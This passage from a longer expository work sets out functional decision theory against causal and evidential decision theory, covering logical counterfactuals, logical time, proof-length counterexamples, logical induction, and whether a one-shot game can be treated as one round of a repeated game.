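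Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of this relation. When a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's answer, what she writes depends causally on the calculator. It also depends logically on the sum, since she would write something else if the sum were different. The relation excludes mere correlation. Suppose the scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

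In Newcomb's problem, a predictor's accurate model of the chooser works out the same answer as the chooser, much as two calculators do when given the same sum. A gene that merely inclines people to take both boxes may correlate very reliably with the choice, but it doesn't compute the choice, just as a calculator's pink casing doesn't compute the sum.

### The formula and the procedure

In the notation of the "do" operator, CDT and FDT differ in what the agent sets:

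CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), x]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(F(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the value of the outcome, E stands for its expected value, and x is what the agent has observed. P contains the agent's probabilities and G is its graph of what depends on what. F(P, G, x) is a node in that graph, and it stands for the output of the agent's decision function when P, G and x are the inputs. The agent applies the formula in four steps:

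1. It draws a causal graph of its situation and adds the node for its own decision function.
2. It draws arrows from that node to everything that computes or models the function, including its own act, the acts of any copies and any accurate predictions.
3. It sets the node to one possible output and follows the consequences along the arrows, leaving everything else as it was.
4. It works out the expected value, does the same for every other output, and chooses the best.

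The model contains a variable for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. This causes no problem, because the agent can name a result it does not yet know. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 also shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

After an observation, a CDT agent updates its probabilities, whereas an FDT agent changes which node it sets. FDT's approach leads to the "updateless" behaviour that matters for commitments.

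The second step contains most of what is new, since the third is an ordinary causal calculation. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a game theorist suggests that FDT may be a way to write down problems that contain very good predictors, rather than a rival to the standard theories. On this reading, standard methods give the right answer once someone has written the problem down properly. But the formula takes the graph as an input and doesn't specify how to draw it.

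### The twin dilemma under three theories

Suppose Row and Column are twins who run the same decision procedure on the same problem, and let q again be Row's probability that Column cooperates.

| Theory | What Row varies when comparing acts | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Row's own act | 2q | 2q + 1 | Defect |
| EDT | Row's act and everything it is evidence for | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
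| FDT | The output of the shared function, and so both acts | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

Under CDT, both twins defect and get 1. Under FDT, Row considers only two worlds: one where the function outputs "cooperate" and both get 2, and one where it outputs "defect" and both get 1. The dominance argument compares Row's payoffs while holding Column's move fixed, so in half of the outcomes it compares, the twins act differently, and FDT excludes those outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which way of constructing them is right.

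They also argue that CDT relies on impossible suppositions. They say that supposing Row's act changes while the function's output does not is like supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. The philosopher Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, rejects this description in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He replies that when causal theorists suppose that someone takes one box, they suppose that the person's decision function outputs one-boxing, which is possible. For exact twins, a causal theorist must also suppose that Row no longer runs the same function as Column. This is coherent, but it sets aside the one fact about Column that Row knows for certain.

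Even if a fault sometimes makes Column do the opposite of what the function outputs, FDT recommends cooperation when the probability that the twins' choices match is above 3/4. EDT has the same threshold, but it counts agreement from any source, not only from the shared function.

EDT and FDT differ on the players who share a trusting or suspicious temperament but otherwise choose independently. Under EDT, a player who does not know its own temperament should cooperate. An FDT player would draw no arrow from its decision function to the other player's choice, because that choice does not come from the function. It would put the chance that the other player cooperates at 0.5 whatever it chose itself. Cooperating would then have an expected value of 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect.

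### The smoking lesion

The standard example used to distinguish FDT from EDT is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. In this hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes some people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% risk of the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

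If smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, EDT values smoking at 11,000 and refraining at 990,000, the same values it gives to taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem, so it recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking because smoking adds 1,000 whether or not the lesion is there. Because the numbers match, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must either take one box and refrain or take both boxes and smoke.

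An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Its causal model has an arrow from its decision function to the prediction, because the predictor has modelled that function, but no arrow from the function to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares have to treat the agent as uncertain which function it is running, because the lesion changes what it wants. If the lesion has probability p, smoking is better by p × 1,000, because only someone with the lesion runs the function whose output the agent is setting. That output does not affect p.

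However, the case is a poor test, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it "badly confused". It requires the agent to be ignorant of its own desires. And in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to deter them would not exist. An EDT agent that knows its own cravings can also use Eells's defence and smoke.

They prefer a case that still works when the agent has perfect self-knowledge. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the rumour is false and the homeowner will pay, or the rumour is true and the homeowner will refuse. For a homeowner who has the letter, paying proves that there are no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying, since it compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000.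 But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. If their probability is t, someone disposed to pay loses an extra $1,000 with probability 1 − t and gains nothing in return. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

### Choosing a rule and using logical causality

FDT departs from CDT in two ways at once, which makes it hard to see which of them produces cooperation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable behind it that fixes how it responds to its causes. For a decision D, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. With U for utility and Obs for what the agent has observed, the three theories become:

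EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], in a graph whose arrows include logical causality

In the twin dilemma, the same source code compiles into both players' rules. On a physical reading, intervening on Row's rule changes only what the compiler produced on Row's machine, so Column's rule stays the same. On a logical reading, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so Column's rule changes too.

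MacDermott and colleagues can then combine either object of choice with each kind of reasoning, giving six theories. Their recommendations for the twin dilemma are:

| What the agent chooses | Evidential | Physical-causal | Logical-causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act, given what it has observed | Cooperate (EDT) | Defect (CDT) | Cooperate |
| A rule, without conditioning on observations | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate (FDT) |

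Each column has the same answer in both rows. An agent that chooses the best rule by its physical effects still defects, because its rule has no physical effect on the twin's. The rows also agree in the twin version of any game in which each player makes a single unconditional choice. Any difference between the answers in these games comes from using logical instead of physical causality, and choosing rules matters only when agents can respond to observations.

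FDT therefore depends heavily on knowing the logical arrows. To apply EDT, one can record what similar agents do and what they get. To apply CDT, one can in principle run a randomised trial that assigns acts to them, provided that no predictor foresees the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues find no corresponding experiment for FDT, even in principle, and call this its epistemic problem. Causal accounts, by comparison, keep getting more precise. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines EDT and CDT with nonparametric structural equation models, a standard tool of causal inference. He adds a "personal decision theory", which tells agents to maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

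MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid logical arrows by choosing a rule evidentially, without conditioning on observations. They think this "updateless EDT" is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that may not be coherent, such as the smoking lesion. If so, twins can have a reason to cooperate even if nobody ever makes sense of logical causality. But that reason would again be evidential, so it would not persuade anyone who objects to choosing acts for their news value.

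### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the problem as follows. Let f be an agent's decision function and x its situation, and suppose that f(x) = b. To compare its options, the agent must ask what would happen if f(x) = c. But f is a fixed function, so f(x) = c is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. A supposition of this kind is called a logical counterfactual, and it belongs to a general class that philosophers call "counterpossibles".

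Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider avoiding such suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, which is not impossible. But a predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with the choice, the agent would have to imagine that all predictors treat its actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which again requires an impossible supposition.

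Schwarz thinks the problem is more fundamental than a missing detail. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If logical counterfactuals work the same way, everything follows from a false claim about the function. Suppose the twins' shared function in fact outputs "cooperate". Then "if it output 'defect', both would get 1" is true, but so is "if it output 'defect', both would get a million", so the twins can't use these counterfactuals to compare the two outputs.

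A weaker kind of supposition might block these inferences, but Schwarz doubts that it would leave the agent with coherent probabilities. The agent would still be certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. The agent would also need to know whether the function would still give its usual output in other problems if it gave a different output in this one. If not, FDT may recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", and sees no good reason why Yudkowsky and Soares don't do this.

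In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would be radically unlike ours, since the laws of nature rely on mathematics. It might have no atoms. A decision theorist who wants to imagine such a world as identical to ours except for one prediction needs to explain how that is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also needs only a narrow class of suppositions, about how copies and predictions would change. The comparison with mathematicians helps more with an agent that has not yet worked out its choice than with one that already knows what it will do, because mathematicians who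 suppose that an open conjecture is false do not know that it is true.

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, the decision theorist Abram Demski says that logical induction partly answers the worry about incoherence. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and it does not require certainty about everything that one's beliefs entail. But Demski grants that it has so far produced only a kind of evidential conditional, which matches FDT in some problems and not in others. He says he would find the difficulty damning if any other theory could avoid it. He thinks none can, because EDT must handle programs that can prove what they will do, and CDT's suppositions are also about mathematics if physics is ultimately mathematics.

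The argument revived in 2026. In *Functional decision theory: not even wrong, also wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers the obvious repair, which is to ask what one would expect on learning that one's algorithm outputs a given act. He argues that this makes FDT a form of updateless EDT and so brings back the smoking lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other algorithms would not help, he argues, because an algorithm could check people for the lesion and damage the health of those who have it. The agent would then again refrain from smoking for no benefit. Defenders therefore need a measure of dependence between algorithms that is not just correlation between their outputs, and he doubts that one exists. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply that defends FDT's recommendations, leaves this objection to people who know the research on logical counterfactuals.

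One commenter on the Bulldog's post shows that the link between near-copies can be proved without relying on statistics. Two twins sit in a red room and a blue room and run the same program, written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. If the program cooperates in the red room, then swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation gives another valid record, in which the program cooperates in the blue room. Translating the program between the languages never changes its behaviour, so the other twin also cooperates. But the proof works only if the twins differ only in labelling. It would not apply to two siblings, or to a human and an alien whose methods are only broadly similar.

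### When two systems compute the same function

The commenter's twins run programs that somebody can read and compare, but MacAskill doubts that there is generally a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means here, but the same answer if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers. The physical facts fit both readings, so on his view FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. If the standard for running the same algorithm is loose, some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

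Demski replies that he has other reasons to need facts about which computation a system performs, such as judging whether an organism is suffering. He agrees that a good account of these facts must not imply that the same computation occurs everywhere, and he regards the lack of such an account as a big challenge for FDT.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) sets aside the definition of sameness and focuses on what an agent can establish and use. Two functions are isomorphic if a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other. MacAskill's calculators are isomorphic, since the relabelling only flips the sign. The agent calculates the CDT act and its expected value, then looks for probable isomorphisms between its decision process and parts of the world. It acts on one only if doing so has a higher expected value than the CDT act, allowing for the chance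 that the isomorphism is false. The agent ignores an imagined isomorphism with the economy because nobody knows how to gain anything from it.

With the payoffs used here, if the agent's CDT calculation assumes that the other player will defect, the agent cooperates when the probability r that the players' procedures are isomorphic is above 1/2. EDT gives the same threshold against a player who either copies or defects. But the rule fails if the causal calculation gives the other player at least an even chance of cooperating. The agent would then value defecting at 2 or more, which cooperation could not beat, so it would defect even against a player it knew to be a copy. To avoid this, the causal value must also account for the isomorphism.

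Predictors that run nothing like the agent's algorithm pose a further problem for FDT. MacAskill imagines a predictor that relies only on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes here, although the case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. He adds that one could turn a mere physical regularity into a full predictor by tiny steps, and FDT's advice would have to change abruptly at some point.

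Demski is willing to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He also points out that every theory's advice jumps when a small change makes one option slightly better than another. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts several jumps. Its agent takes both boxes against the nationality predictor and one box against a faithful simulation. An agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation takes one box inside it and both boxes outside it. These replies make the jumps less strange, but accepting them means giving up the idea that FDT supports one-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

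Meulemans and colleagues treat the similarity of two agents as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They measure it by the information that the agents' policies share, or by how much shorter a joint description of their programs is than two separate ones. Their agents reason evidentially, so they do not have to separate logical dependence from other correlations. The measure therefore does not supply the arrows of logical dependence that FDT needs.

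The practical tests in *Pragmatic FDT* include reading code, trying to make two systems diverge by feeding them varied inputs, and checking a predictor's record in randomised trials. An agent cannot run any of these tests on a civilisation beyond its horizon. It would have to base its value for r on an argument about how distant reasoners are likely to think. If it finds no such argument, *Pragmatic FDT* recommends that it follow CDT and defect.

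## Logical time as an order of computations

In functional decision theory, arrows run from a function to everything that computes or predicts it. These arrows put computations in an order, which is informally called logical time. One computation is later than another if it depends on the other's result, no matter when or where either one runs.

### The imagined game and the real one

Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) introduced the concept. He recalls that the term came up in a conference call, but not who used it first. His opening example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines how the game would continue, sees that she would lose within a few moves, and moves something else. The imagined game is never played on a board, but the real game depends on how it turns out, so the real game is logically later. If a computer in another galaxy analysed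 the same line a thousand years afterwards, it would repeat the same computation, and the result would still come before her move in logical time.

Demski writes that Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned the idea in an earlier post. Borrowing a distinction from physics, Garrabrant divided the computations in a network into those in an agent's past, which affect what it observes or which algorithm it runs, and those in its future, which its output affects. The rest are "space-like separated" from the agent, and someone working out every value in the network could compute them before or after the agent's output and get the same results.

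Garrabrant wanted to know where ordinary probability applies. The standard arguments for it assume that a fact doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. This assumption fails for things in an agent's own future. His example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence", which the reader makes true or false by assigning it a probability.

Two civilisations beyond each other's horizon are space-like separated physically, but not necessarily in logical time. If one works out what the other will do, its conclusion is logically later than the other's decision, even though no signal passes between them. If the two are exact twins, neither's act is logically later than the other's, because both depend on the same logically earlier function.

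Physical and logical order can also conflict. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box before the chooser decides, but the prediction depends on the outcome of the chooser's reasoning. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021) identifies this conflict as the main source of confusion about the problem, because people want to place the decision before the box is filled, although physically it comes after.

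### Predicting as coming later

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker will die in the desert unless a driver takes him to town. The driver will do so only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay on arrival, when the hitchhiker will have nothing more to gain by paying. Demski makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who judges the hitchhiker's honesty from his face. Ekman relies on experience with similar people rather than running the hitchhiker's reasoning. In Demski's picture, his forecast and the hitchhiker's conduct both depend on a fact much earlier in logical time, which governs how faces relate to behaviour.

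An agent that tries to predict something is therefore trying to be later than the thing it predicts. When two agents try to predict each other, each is trying to be the later one. If each simulates the other in full, neither simulation finishes, because each contains the other. Being earlier can also be an advantage, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

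Demski thinks traditional game theory relies on such a loop, because a Nash equilibrium in effect lets each player come after the other. He leaves open whether logical time can really contain loops or whether they are a flaw in the models.

The comparison with Nash equilibrium is imprecise, though, because an equilibrium doesn't require a loop. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* sorts pairs of decisions by what each player can respond to: neither can respond to the other, only the first can, only the second can, or both can, which is the only case that is a loop. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would want to change their move if they learned the other's, but neither needs to have learned it. Two players who defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defection dominates are in equilibrium even if neither has considered the other's choice. Programs that read each other's code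 can form a loop, because each one's choice can respond to the other's, and some of these loops are stable.

### Ordering statements by length of proof

Demski also offers a more exact model, in which a machine lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in order of the length of its shortest proof. A theorem's place in the list is its logical time. A reasoner that has read every proof of up to n characters knows the theorems up to that point in the list and has to guess at the rest.

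Program outputs also appear in the list. If a program halts, one can prove what it returns by writing out every step of the run, so the results of long computations tend to appear late. But the shortest proof may be far shorter than the run. For example, a program might count to a billion and then cooperate unconditionally. A few lines of reasoning about its code prove that it will cooperate, so a predictor can know its move long before the counting ends.

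This model also suggests a reply to the objection that anything follows from a false claim about a function. Suppose the twins' shared function outputs "cooperate", but only after a long calculation. "If it outputs 'defect', both get 1" has a short proof, which needs only the payoff table and the fact that both twins run the function. "If it outputs 'defect', both get a million" is also a theorem, but proving it requires first doing the long calculation to show that the function doesn't output "defect". The sensible conditional therefore comes earlier in the list. Garrabrant conjectured that, in general, if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not-Y", then Y would happen if X were true.

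The conjecture is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible acts. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while act 2 always pays 5. The agent takes act 1 if it finds a proof in PA that act 1 would pay 10, and otherwise takes act 2. Since PA is consistent, one would expect act 1 to pay 10. Yet PA proves that it would pay 0:

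1. Assume that the agent takes act 1 and gets something other than 0. PA must then be consistent.
2. The agent takes act 1 only after finding a proof that it pays 10, so such a proof exists. PA can also verify that the agent finds it and therefore takes act 1.
3. PA thus proves what step 1 assumed. As PA is consistent, adding the assumption to it cannot produce a contradiction.
4. So PA together with the assumption proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that, so PA refutes the assumption.

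The agent never finds the proof it is looking for, so it takes act 2 and gets 5. If it searches only proofs up to a certain length, PA can also prove that act 1 would yield 10, but every such proof is longer than the limit, and the short proof gives the wrong answer.

The problem is the second step, which reasons backwards from the act to the proof search that caused it. This inference is logically valid, but it isn't the way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Pearl's "do" operator prevents the same mistake in causal diagrams by cutting the links from an act to its causes, but proof length has no equivalent. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried a related measure, which also met a counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length to give impossible suppositions well-defined consequences, but well-defined consequences can still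 be wrong. An order of proofs is therefore at best a rough guide to what depends on what.

### A predictor with stronger axioms

Proof length also depends on the axioms. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is stronger than PA. It can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about numbers is true. Some facts that have only long proofs in PA have short proofs in ZFC. A reasoner can therefore be "later" in two ways, by reading longer proofs or by using stronger axioms. Demski calls this two-dimensional logical time. Two agents can each be later than the other, one in each of these ways.

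The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows what happens in Newcomb's problem when each side has one of these advantages. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act will pay $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act will pay $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof.

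| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent cannot run through the predictor's whole search, but it can prove in ZFC that the prediction will be correct. It therefore proves that taking one box will pay $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that any act will pay more, so it takes one box.

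In the second case, the agent can trace the predictor's entire search and find out whether the box is full. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 whichever answer it finds. The predictor can't trace the agent's much longer search, but it can use ZFC to prove that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty. The philosopher Gary Drescher described this kind of problem, in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent that has it.

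The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row is the agent, and Column cooperates only if it proves that Row will. If Row has the stronger axioms and a limit on proof length, it proves that Column will match its move, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If Row has the weaker axioms and no limit, it works out Column's move and defects, because defecting adds 1 to its payoff. Column proves in advance that Row will defect, so Column defects too and each gets 1. The result doesn't depend on a particular length limit, since *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two outcomes with idealised oracles, which answer questions that no ordinary program can settle.

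In Demski's reading, the agent with the weaker logic cannot see that it is in a loop. It concludes that the predictor has a short proof and comes earlier in logical time, so nothing the agent does can affect the prediction. An outside observer can see that agents who act as if they control the prediction do better. A comment on the Newcomb post partially defends taking both boxes, on the grounds that the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so has no proof that the predictor deserves trust. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing and has no proof that doing so would pay $1,000,000.

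### Logical induction

Real reasoners rarely have proofs about each other and must rely on probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) models such reasoning as a market with a share for every mathematical sentence, which pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day n is the price of its share that day. A theorem prover releases results gradually. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

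Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. At each point, the possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values that fits the theorems released so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit with an efficient strategy, meaning one for which the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

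A logical inductor can become confident in theorems before they are proved. If a program can efficiently write down a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the inductor's probability for φₙ on day n tends to 1, however hard the theorems are to prove. For example, suppose that a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. The inductor eventually becomes confident, by day n, that the program's nth output will be one of these numbers, even if computing that output would take vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones before anyone proves them.

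Demski uses this to merge the two dimensions of logical time. He says that logical induction eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict, so more computing time can roughly substitute for stronger axioms. The results in *Logical Induction* explain why. If ZFC has a quick proof of what a program returns, and the result is true, PA can prove the same fact by tracing the run. A list of such facts is therefore a list of PA theorems with long proofs, and an inductor learns to believe the theorems on such a list before they are proved. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that sees only PA's theorems also learns to expect no contradiction among ZFC proofs up to any length a program can specify.

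The merger is incomplete, however. The inductor's probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, never reaches 1, although ZFC proves it. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. An inductor would still meet the definition if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with nonsense, so the definition doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular day.

### Why an early prediction can fail

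An inductor that has run only briefly can often forecast the choices of one with far more computing power, as long as the powerful agent has settled into a reliable pattern. Two agents can therefore still predict each other well by studying what similar agents do in similar situations. But a prediction that relies on anything other than running the predicted computation may be wrong. Demski says this breaks the loop, because the late agent's actual decision always adds a little information, even to a very good forecast. He sees the same risk in the purely logical case, where the stronger axioms a predictor adopts may be inconsistent.

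A loop arises when a sentence's truth depends on the inductor's own price for it. Suppose that each day n has a sentence that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy a share if the price were clearly lower, since it would be sure to pay $1, and sell if the price were clearly higher, since it would be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price tends to 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Similarly, if a player cooperates only when an inductor's forecast chance of cooperation is below 80%, the forecast would settle near 80% and the inductor would remain uncertain about each move.

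Evidential reasoning favours cooperation when an early predictor's accuracy is above 3/4, so it can still favour cooperation when the predictor is fallible.

### Learning agents that still defect

Demski reports that agents who choose by logical induction converge, more or less, to correlated equilibria, even though they predict each other this well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so they would get 1 each. He finds this paradoxical, since each agent considers only the payoff from its current decision and still ends up with a worse payoff from that same decision.

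*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives the proof. Inductors of similar strength play the same game repeatedly, and each picks the act with the highest expected payoff given that it picks it. This rule is evidential, but the proof assumes "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the long run, learning its own move gives a player no information about the others' moves. Evidential and causal reasoning then recommend the same acts, and the result follows by an argument about players who learn from past play. The result is not specific to logical induction. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, prove that players reach the set of correlated equilibria just by switching more often to strategies they regret not having used.

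That assumption excludes the cases that matter most for cooperation without contact. It fails for exact copies whose moves always match, because one player's move completely reveals the other's. A reader of the proof asked whether it holds in any interesting case, such as perfectly symmetric players. It also fails when one player is much stronger. Suppose a weak inductor wins by choosing the opposite side of a coin from its opponent, and gets a small consolation prize if both choose heads. A far stronger opponent foresees nearly every choice, so the weak inductor does best to choose heads almost every time and take the prize. This outcome is not a correlated equilibrium.

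The same post describes how two inductors playing chicken could learn to take turns. One starts out biased towards driving straight on even days, and the other on odd days. Each learns to swerve on the other's days, and the pattern persists after the biases fade because an inductor that drives straight on the other's day crashes. This pattern is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium of the single game. The post doesn't prove that inductors would generally end up this way.

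### Whether agents would share one order

Demski asks readers not to take logical time too seriously. He calls it an informal aid to intuition that formally adds nothing to logical causality. A full theory of which computations depend on which would give their order, but without one the order is as uncertain as the arrows in FDT's graphs. MIRI's later post is more ambitious but concedes that nobody understands where logical time comes from or how an agent could learn it.

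That post tries to remove the loops by letting a rough version of an event occur at a different time from the detailed version. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the choice comes before the box is filled, and the physical choice comes after. Standard causal diagrams handle this badly because the detailed version fully determines the rough one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to rough, the opposite of the direction required. The post presents this problem as a preamble to separate work on finite factored sets, a framework that infers an order in time from patterns of independence.

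Commenters on Demski's post also questioned the name. Gordon Seidoh Worley thought "logical" was an odd word for it and preferred "functional", because the idea defines time by what it does instead of what it is made of. Demski kept "logical time" because he likes the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet any logical system has an order in which one thing follows from another. That order depends on the system and on how proof length is measured.

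Another commenter, dranorter, asked when agents would have reason to use compatible orders. He recalled the example that first made the term appealing, in which Ekman has just caught the hitchhiker lying about whether he will pay. Repeating the promise won't help. The hitchhiker has to show that he has learned from logically earlier versions of himself. One took the ride without paying, and a later one died in the desert because Ekman had learned from the first. The hitchhiker also has to show that further thinking during the drive won't change his decision. This would be easier if he and Ekman shared one idea of logical time and knew that they did, but agents may be unable to share one, or may gain by using different ones.

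In the two versions of Newcomb's problem above, the agent can do worse when it and the predictor disagree about which computation comes first. When the agent with ZFC takes one box, both sides treat its decision as earlier than the prediction. When the agent with PA takes both, each side treats the other as earlier, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Agents in contact might discover such a mismatch, but civilisations beyond each other's horizon would have to guess which order the other uses.

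## Treating a single game as one round of a repeated game

A chess player who imagines moving her bishop and sees that she would lose has, in a sense, already lost a game. Similarly, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have worked out how other plays of the dilemma turn out before making a move. Demski concludes that all games are repeated games in logical time. If he is right, two players who meet only once can use strategies that normally require many meetings.

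### Smaller versions as earlier rounds

Demski's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent forecasts how its game will go by examining similar games that are small enough to work out.
2. Its decision depends on how those games turn out, so it comes after them in logical time.
3. The similar games include the very same game between the same players, with less time for both to think.
4. The agent therefore has a record of how the other player behaves, and can make its own move depend on that record.

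Tit-for-tat, one strategy that uses such a record, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose both players in a one-shot dilemma follow it. With no time to think, neither has a record to consult, so both cooperate. With one minute, each works out that the other would have cooperated with no time, and so cooperates. The same reasoning repeats for each additional minute, up to the time the players actually have. If Column would defect after three minutes, Row would defect after four.

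In an ordinary repeated game with the payoffs used here, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when the probability p of another round is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 3 − 2p, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 3/(1 + p). If p is at least 1/2, neither gets more than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Demski supplies a history of play but doesn't specify what takes the place of p.

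In this argument, games that are merely similar also count as earlier rounds. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) gives some support for this. Its "Bayesian Reciprocator", an agent that models other players' minds, can sustain cooperation even when no two games are the same. But it learns from how others actually behave, whereas Demski's agent has to reason about games nobody has played.

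### Doubts about tit-for-tat

Demski later questioned his reliance on tit-for-tat. In *Pavlov Generalizes*, he points out that outside a simple dilemma, an agent using the strategy has to pick out the other agents from their surroundings, infer what they value, decide what counts as cooperation, and judge whether they have cooperated.

In a logical setting, a tit-for-tat player would copy the move it predicts the other player will make now, instead of the previous one. If two players each cooperate with exactly the probability they expect from the other, they can settle at any probability of cooperation. Demski proposes that each player cooperate slightly more often than it expects the other to, which pushes both towards full cooperation. However, such a player would also cooperate with a rock that has "I cooperate" engraved on it.

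As an alternative, he considers Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move if the result was good and otherwise changes it. A player using Pavlov needs to know only their own payoffs. The strategy also recovers well from mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting forever, whereas two Pavlov players who count payoffs of 2 and 3 as good both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

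A logical version would do what it predicts it will do if it expects a good result, and otherwise try to prove its own prediction wrong. Demski calls this part of his proposal very sketchy and thinks tit-for-tat-style reasoning may hold up better in the long run.

### The missing future

Tit-for-tat works in a repeated game because defecting now lowers a player's payoff later. In a single game, the later rounds would have to be versions of the game in which the players think for longer. But only the version that the players act on gives them a payoff.

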